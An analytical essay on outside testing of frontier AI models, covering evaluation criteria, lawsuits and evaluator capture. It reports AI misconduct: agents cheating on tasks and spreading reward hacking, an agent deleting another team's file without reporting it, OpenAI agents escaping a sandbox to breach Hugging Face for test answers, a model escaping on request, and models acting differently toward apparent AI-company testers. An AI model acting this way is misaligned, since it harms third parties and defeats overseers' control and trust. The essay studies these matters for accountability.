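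Gray Swan also had to define cheating, and its definition includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Someone with a narrower definition might call that careless rather than dishonest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out answers from nearby data, and found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent in 13 models. Those models are mostly older than the ones Gray Swan tested, and none are the same, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the two definitions would probably give different rates even on the same models.

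An agent's behaviour on its own may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that plans to use hundreds of agents together, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shouldn't rely on cheating rates measured one agent at a time.

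The ranking of models also depends on which harm is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. An overall safety score would hide this, which is a good reason to publish the results for each harm.

### Harms too small for a safety framework

Some harms never come close to a catastrophic-risk threshold, however common they become. Gray Swan measures two such harms, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "dark patterns" (tricks that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make). Its November 2026 results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen were 17.0 per cent for sycophancy and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns.

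An evaluator who tested only against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have no reason to look for either, because a model that talks someone into keeping an unwanted subscription falls far short of the company's definition of severe harm. The European code and Google DeepMind's framework do cover harmful manipulation, but a small nudge repeated across many conversations could still stay below a threshold for severe harm.

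Developers can reasonably reply that they left these harms out on purpose. A safety framework that treated flattery as seriously as biological weapons would be useless for deciding when to halt development, and OpenAI handles some lesser harms through other policies. The tracker makes the same distinction by separating catastrophic risks from general ones. The omission is a problem only if outsiders take "below every threshold" to mean "safe", or if the safety framework is the only document anyone checks.

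### Is there enough time for a broad test?

The best argument for a narrow test is that evaluators have little time and limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws on a January 2026 review of public information about evaluators' time and access. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

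A team that spread 40 working hours evenly over 20 harms would have two hours for each, barely enough to run an existing test and read the results. Charnock and colleagues found that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and often find only obvious problems. A team with so little time may do better to study one or two dangerous capabilities properly.

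Limited access also restricts what evaluators can measure. Most could send a model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but couldn't examine its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator with full access to a closed model's internals. Evaluators who can test only the public version face limits on how many requests they can send, and that version's safeguards can hide what the model can do.

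More access can partly make up for a lack of time. If evaluators can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate some success rates from fewer runs. This should help more with short answers than with a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps. More time doesn't always replace access, because prompts alone may never reveal a hidden behaviour that would be visible inside the model.

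Evaluators' position has improved since January. Anthropic gives METR employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI's embedded assessments last weeks or months. These arrangements cover only a few evaluators and companies, but they make having only a week a weaker excuse for a narrow test.

The shortage of expert time also matters less for broad tests that already exist. Once someone has built 25 cheating scenarios, running them on another model takes far less work than designing a new biology study. Evaluators could run standard tests on every model and save their experts for results that are close to a threshold or unexpectedly bad. The standard tests need to include harms that the developer hasn't listed, or they will miss the same harms the developer did.

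### Testing the two approaches on one model

An experiment could show how much the choice of criterion matters. Two teams of similar skill would test the same unreleased model with the same access, budget and time. One team would use the developer's declared thresholds, and the other would use a published list of harms that the developer did not write. Both would test with safeguards off and on. A third group would then judge how serious each finding was without knowing which team had made it.

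The most useful result would be a list of the serious problems that only one team found. If the first team found nearly everything important and could also rule out much lower success rates, the case for broad testing before release would be considerably weaker. If the second team kept finding serious dangers that the framework didn't mention, evaluators would have good reason to stop letting developers choose what gets tested.

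The experiment would need more than one model, because a single result might reflect an unusually good framework or unusually clever team. The teams could swap roles on the next model, and the experiment should include several developers. Researchers could track what goes wrong after each release and check which team had warned of it in its report. The current embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic would be a practical place to start, because both companies have already agreed to let outsiders in for more than a week.

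## Which findings lead to consequences

Even well-chosen, well-run tests may change nothing. A finding has practical consequences if it embarrasses the developer, persuades it to change a model or delay a release, or exposes it to legal liability. Supporters of testing against developers' own thresholds can argue that a company that has broken its own promise can't easily call the standard unfair. Those who prefer independent definitions can argue that it is hard to dismiss a finding as a technicality when the model has hurt someone.

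### OpenAI's disputed promise

In February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 made such frameworks binding, OpenAI faced one of the clearest allegations that a developer had broken its own safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

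OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which the company calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

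The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The immediate consequence was therefore bad publicity. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

The case also shows that a broken promise can be hard to prove. A reviewer would have to decide what OpenAI had promised and, if OpenAI's reading was right, whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. Outside tests of autonomy before the release could have narrowed the dispute, but they couldn't have settled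 what the framework meant.

Ambiguity also gives a company some legal protection. OpenAI might be able to use SB 53's good-faith exemption to defend what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex, even if a court rejected its reading. It would have a weaker defense against the separate charge of failing to follow its framework, because the exemption covers only statements.

### When a company withdraws a promise

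A company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

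SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so an evaluator's report that a company has done this does not by itself show a violation. Embarrassment is also a weak penalty when four leading companies have done much the same thing, because customers who object have few alternatives.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. California could not have used SB 53 to enforce that commitment because the law did not take effect until almost six months later.

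A finding can embarrass a developer only after someone publishes it. OpenAI's sample contract terms, published in 2025, treat anything an outside assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. Assessors must also submit their publications to OpenAI for approval, which the company says it uses to check confidentiality and accuracy. Under those terms, the developer may be the only party able to act on a finding before the model's release, whichever criterion the evaluator used.

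### Fixing problems before release

A private finding can still be useful if the developer acts on it. The outside review of gpt-oss is a modest example. After working with the reviewers for several weeks, OpenAI changed how it tested whether malicious retraining could bring the model to OpenAI's High level. The company then published the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

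The reviewers changed a test that informed the release, which is a smaller achievement than changing the model or delaying its release. But their work shows that an outside check against a declared threshold can affect a developer's decisions without a public accusation.

Evaluators can also find weak safeguards. In its early account of testing, the AI Security Institute expected that developers could improve their safeguards after learning which attacks had worked or which plainly harmful requests a model had answered. This hardly requires the evaluator and developer to agree on a threshold. If a model provides help that its developer tried to block, both will see that as a fault, and the developer may be able to fix it without retraining the model.

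Findings about a model's capabilities are harder to act on than findings that a safeguard plainly failed. A developer can't easily remove a model's ability to hack without also making it worse at ordinary programming, and the developer may dispute that the ability is dangerous at all. The choice of criterion therefore matters more for capability findings.

If an evaluator reports a weakness and the company fixes it before launch, the public may see only that the model's safeguards work. To show that the evaluator made a difference, the company would need to publish which version it had supplied, what kind of weakness the evaluator found, what it changed and how the new version did in a second test. It could publish this without explaining how anyone got past the safeguards. Even this would not prove that the fix depended on the evaluator, because the company's own staff might have found the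 weakness soon afterward.

The evaluator also has to finish in time. The institute's early plan had three levels of testing. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If those raised concerns, staff would spend another one to two weeks on manual testing, and serious concerns could lead to several more weeks of work with outside experts or human volunteers. A model that raised concerns at every level could take more than a month to test. Evaluators with only a week of access would finish the first level at best.

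Developers' own thresholds have an advantage here because the developer has already promised to act if they are crossed. A finding based on an independent definition of harm can force a change only if someone has the power to require one, as the European Commission now does and US officials would under the bills in Congress.

### The July 2026 break-in

The largest documented consequences came from an actual attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the open internet. Hundreds of AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

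The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and OpenAI learned only days later that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That month it also called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). These changes are bigger than those the gpt-oss reviewers obtained, but they came only after an attack on an outside company.

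This event would not have counted as a disaster under either OpenAI's thresholds or California's definition of catastrophe. OpenAI had not rated the unreleased model Critical, and nobody has reported damage close to SB 53's limits. The law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but KQED explains that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

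A government can define harm without any help from the industry and still set the threshold so high that the most useful warnings fall below it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on an independent definition. It would make sense to set a much lower threshold for reporting than for blocking a release, because reporting is a small burden on a company and officials need to learn from near misses. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

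### Investigations and private lawsuits

State officials could act without a model crossing a catastrophic threshold. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama went further and announced a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

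Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a court to prohibit the company from knowingly causing further unauthorized access to other people's computers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or that violate other laws. LASST says OpenAI violated the state's data access and fraud statutes. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

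Four other groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law on 12 November. LASST's lawyers are working on that case too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Most of these incidents are far less serious than mass casualties, but a court can examine them as specific events, whereas a test score is only a prediction.

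Prosecutors can also combine claims about promises with claims about harm. Florida did this in June, before the Hugging Face attack, when it sued OpenAI over deaths and other harms that it linked to ChatGPT. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten counts, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation as well as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

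### What California has to prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large.

Bonta relies on both broken assurances and foreseeable harm. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight. It calls such statements misleading and says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections and put them in a flawed testing environment. It adds that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents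 had escaped.

| | Misleading assurances | Foreseeable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Did OpenAI describe its testing accurately? | Did OpenAI expose the public to an unreasonable danger? |
| Most useful evidence | Public statements, internal policies and monitoring records | Earlier escapes, warnings to staff and the precautions available |
| Likely dispute | Whether the statements were specific enough to be false | How much care OpenAI owed to outsiders, and whether one attack shows a danger to the public |
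| How OpenAI could prevent a repeat | Test more safely, or promise less | Test more safely |

The last row shows the main weakness of relying on promises. If a court only prohibited OpenAI from misleading people about its safeguards, the company could comply by honestly describing weak ones. An order based on the danger itself would require the company to change how it tests models, whatever it had promised.

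A claim about promises is still valuable because it concerns facts the company should know best. The state can compare a public statement about constant monitoring with records of what staff monitored. It doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster was or decide what precautions a reasonable AI company would take. The claim could succeed even if the attack had failed, since the public would have received the same inaccurate assurance.

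*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Bonta seems to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If other careful developers have had similar failures, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if everyone knew about the problem, OpenAI will have more trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

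### Cause, knowledge and duty

A plaintiff suing over harm usually has to show that the defendant caused the harm and failed to take the care it owed. Causation is unusually easy to show in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI acknowledges that its models carried out the attack. According to Lotz, a California law signed in 2025 also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

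Many of the harms that evaluators test for would be harder to trace to a developer. Suppose a criminal uses a model while planning a biological attack. The developer could argue that the criminal already had the necessary skills or would have found the same information elsewhere. An uplift study could help a court decide whether that is plausible, but it would measure groups of people in an experiment, so it could not prove what this criminal would have done without the model.

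Knowledge is a bigger obstacle in the OpenAI cases. Lotz reports that LASST accuses OpenAI employees or officers of causing the unauthorized access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. If true, this helps the company against an accusation of knowing misconduct but supports California's claim that OpenAI monitored its agents badly. California's argument depends more on what OpenAI should have expected than on whether anyone there knew about the attack at the time.

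Independent tests could be important evidence for this kind of claim, even if the evaluator sets no threshold. If an outside team had warned OpenAI in June that its agents could escape from a similar sandbox, the company could hardly have called the July attack a surprise. Results from other developers can also serve as warnings. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so, and then reached the wider internet. An OpenAI lawyer could reply that breaking out on request differs from doing so uninvited, but the test had shown that a model could do it.

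A company that commissions more outside tests will discover more dangers, and a plaintiff may later use those findings to show what the company knew. The company might therefore ask evaluators to give their worst results orally or to avoid certain subjects. Courts and lawmakers could discourage this by treating prompt action on a warning as evidence of care and refusal to test for a known danger as evidence of carelessness.

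Even with good evidence of foreseeability, California has to connect an attack on one company with a danger to the public. The state argues that everyone with an internet-connected computer may have to pay for protection against unsafe AI experiments. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That suggests a continuing problem, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was and how many tests the company ran. Eighty escapes in 800 tests would be far worse than 80 in eight million, but even the lower rate would be too high if one escape could shut down a hospital.

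### What a record of enforcement would need to show

California's suit may not settle which criterion gives people more power over developers, because the state could win by combining the two arguments. The rulings on the individual claims would therefore be more informative than the overall result. If a judge rejected the nuisance claim but allowed the claim about misleading assurances, prosecutors would have reason to rely more on companies' promises. The opposite result would strengthen the case for independent definitions of harm. A settlement would be much less informative, unless OpenAI admitted particular facts or accepted specific duties.

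The most informative cases would separate the two arguments. An accusation like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex is useful because it concerns an alleged broken promise rather than an injury. If officials regularly penalized companies for such breaches, declared thresholds would have legal force before anyone got hurt. If officials acted only after an attack, a framework would mainly serve as evidence in lawsuits about harm.

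Cases in which a company kept its promises but its model still hurt someone would show whether following its own rules protects a developer from liability. If courts held such companies responsible, developers would have to consider harms that their frameworks leave out. If courts usually excused them because they had complied, a weak framework could help a developer avoid liability, and evaluators who checked only compliance would help make that possible.

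A fair record also has to include findings that led to nothing. Suppose evaluators reported 100 broken promises and four harmful models, and officials penalized five companies for the promises and three for the models. The penalty rates would be 5 per cent for broken promises and 75 per cent for harmful models, but a record of penalties alone would make reporting broken promises look more effective. Even the rates could mislead if most of the promises concerned paperwork and all the harms were large, so researchers would need to compare cases of similar seriousness. They would also need to count problems that developers fixed before release, since a repair that prevents harm is a better result than a fine.

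Researchers would then have to check how companies responded. A fine for breaking a promise would do little good if it led every developer to make its next framework vaguer. A successful lawsuit over harm could also backfire if companies stopped commissioning tests that might be used against them.

Researchers won't be able to calculate how often a warning of either kind led a company to act until officials or external evaluators can see the full list of incidents and the findings that preceded them. Much of that information is still inside the companies. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Barmann that it had engaged constructively with the office.

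## Capture of evaluators and of the criteria they use

When test results can end up in court, companies have more reason to influence them. Evaluators are captured when they go easy on a model because they depend on its developer for money, access or their next job, or because a contract stops them from publishing what they found. Criteria are captured when the developer, or someone else with a stake in the verdict, shapes the definition of danger. An honest evaluator can then measure a model accurately and still reach the verdict the developer wanted.

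An evaluator that tests against a developer's declared threshold lets the developer set the criterion from the start. The developer writes the threshold openly and can revise it, so it can control the criterion without anyone being dishonest. The evaluator can still protect its own independence, for example by refusing to let the developer decide how thoroughly it tests.

Developers may come to control a definition of harm that began as independent. Companies lobby, as OpenAI did against California's SB 53, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with its own figures for catastrophic harm. The public can read a bill and argue with it, but can't as easily see how much officials rely on companies' expertise. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the US government's unpublished testing framework. The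 companies may only have corrected technical mistakes, but outsiders who can't read the draft or the comments can't tell whether officials also made concessions to them.

Politicians can also manipulate a definition of harm. A government that wants fast releases can raise a threshold, and one that dislikes a particular company can apply the threshold more strictly to that company's models.

### An experiment with paid auditors

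In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured each plant's pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking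 them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
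- Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

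| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings just under the limit when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for soot and similar particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent were over it. Many auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

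The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the reform than at the others, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think these plants made most of the reductions because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. When a reading was more than 10 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent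 of the time. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and spot checks would help less if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors.

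### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies well to AI evaluators. Gujarat already had certificates, time limits and penalties, but the same audit firms behaved differently when someone else chose and paid them. AI evaluators may care more about catastrophic risk than these auditors did about soot, and many have a public reputation to protect. But the Gujarat case suggests that it is risky to rely on good character and rules that nobody enforces.

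Spot checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors with the same equipment, so a large difference suggested that an auditor had lied. Two honest AI evaluators can get different scores because one has better tools. If the first gets a model to complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the second, checking the result, manages only 40 per cent, a bonus for agreement would penalise the better evaluator. It would be fairer to have the checker rerun the first team's recorded set-up on the same version of the model, which would expose invented results without discouraging skill.

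A model may also behave differently for different testers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a Transluce study that gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. A surprise check therefore works best if the model can't recognize the checker.

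Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. Where nobody has comparable power over an AI developer, more honest reports might change its behavior much less.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's plants had to meet a legal limit for each pollutant that neither they nor their auditors could change. The experiment is therefore evidence only about capture of the evaluator. A plant over the limit needed an auditor willing to record a false number just under it to get a good report. A developer that writes its own threshold can set it just above the true number and pass even if the evaluator is honest.

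### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when firms control part of the criterion. Banks must fund some of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets the basic minimum at 8 per cent of a bank's "risk-weighted" assets. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million and requires €4 million of capital. With a risk weight of 75 per cent, it requires €6 million.

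Under the original Basel rules, banks took risk weights from a fixed table. The Basel II rules of 2004 let banks calculate the weights with their own models, if their supervisors approved, using estimates such as each borrower's chance of default. Supporters argued that banks knew their borrowers best, much as supporters of declared thresholds argue that developers know their models best. The 8 per cent rule stayed the same for everyone, but banks now supplied many of the numbers that determined how much capital they had to hold. A developer has similar influence over a threshold if it decides what counts as a "hardened" target.

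In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison of how 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the differences could move the reported ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within 1 point of the benchmark.

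Two percentage points in either direction is a big difference. A bank with €10 billion of capital reports a capital ratio of 12 per cent if its risk-weighted assets are €83 billion, and 8 per cent if they are €125 billion. The most cautious bank's models would therefore rate similar assets as about one and a half times as risky as the least cautious bank's would.

Some of this variation was innocent, because banks had different data and national supervisors had different rules. But other studies found banks understating risk in ways that are harder to excuse. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the real ones. Loans under the banks' own models had lower risk weights than loans under the fixed table, yet they defaulted more often. The banks also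 charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared US banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers and found that those short of capital tended to report lower risk.

AI developers could easily follow the same pattern, agreeing on which of two models is better at hacking but disagreeing about whether either is dangerous. A developer with a release at stake, like a bank short of capital, has the most to gain from a low estimate of risk.

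In 2017 the Basel Committee let banks keep using their own models, but restricted the models' use for some kinds of loan and added a floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. AI regulators could set a similar floor by letting developers write their own thresholds as long as none was looser than a public minimum. This would limit how much a developer could gain from a convenient definition, while still letting a developer with better information set stricter thresholds.

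### How AI evaluators get money and access

AI evaluators have several sources of support. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with models and computing power. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Philanthropists have also provided some support, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

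Bodies that help write audit standards need the same protection from their donors' influence as those that run the tests. One such body is AVERI, the research institute where Miles Brundage works. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, from donors including the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described those employees as people who want more accountability, which is plausible, since they gave as individuals. But an insurer benefits from audits that make AI risks easier to price, and the employees may own shares in companies that AVERI's standards would affect. Nobody has shown that these donors influenced AVERI's work.

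An evaluator that accepts no money can still depend on a developer for access. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe it will lose the next job or access to the next model if its report is harsh. Outsiders can't easily check whether that has happened, because developers and evaluators usually negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. OpenAI's sample terms are public, which is unusual.

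The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for independence, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and say it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company under test. They also cite it in support of two further rules, that payment must not depend on results and that evaluators must be free to choose their own metrics and define success and failure. The second rule matters most for capture of the criteria, because an evaluator that agrees to test only against a developer's threshold gives up some of that freedom unless it can also report what the threshold misses.

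Brundage and colleagues would go further than disclosure. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company under audit, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want audit firms to avoid relying too heavily on one client. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when a client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a firm that worked equally for all five and had no other clients would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

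They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. Unless the companies give up the right to choose and pay these auditors, they will start under an arrangement much like Gujarat's old one.

Embedded evaluators face a subtler, social pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would make them less effective. A reasonable compromise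 would be to have embedded evaluators gather the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the company write the verdict.

Chiodo and Edwards also disagree with Anthropic's Dario Amodei over what embedded evaluators could publish. Amodei proposed giving evaluators the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. That promise is useful, but "proprietary" could cover a lot, and Edwards expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing the number of passages the company removed and its reason for each.

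### People who change sides

The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law shows how small this field is. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of serious incidents under the law. A third writer, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. Ball and Stosz also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing.

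According to the report, Cuéllar, Ball and Chen finished their work on it before they moved. None of these moves is evidence that anyone changed a recommendation to please an employer. Few people understand both AI and policy, so most of them will work for several kinds of organization. The moves also spread knowledge in both directions, and California probably benefits from hiring someone who has studied its law closely.

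Evaluators who hope to work for a developer one day may let that hope influence the criteria and findings they write, well before they change jobs. Disclosure after a move can't show whether this happened. A waiting period helps more, because it makes a favorable report less likely to lead straight to a job, but it will also make some experts refuse to become evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could take on narrow technical tasks instead of leading an audit.

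### The dispute over British access

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't have to please paying clients, but it still needs developers to share their models. In September 2026 it lost early access to some of the most important ones. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

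Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the administration said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

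That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in American networks. But it meant a government with its own interests could decide when another country's evaluator saw a model. Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its funding did not prevent this.

The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that US developers could again share new models with the institute before release. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. By then, the institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had been public for about a month.

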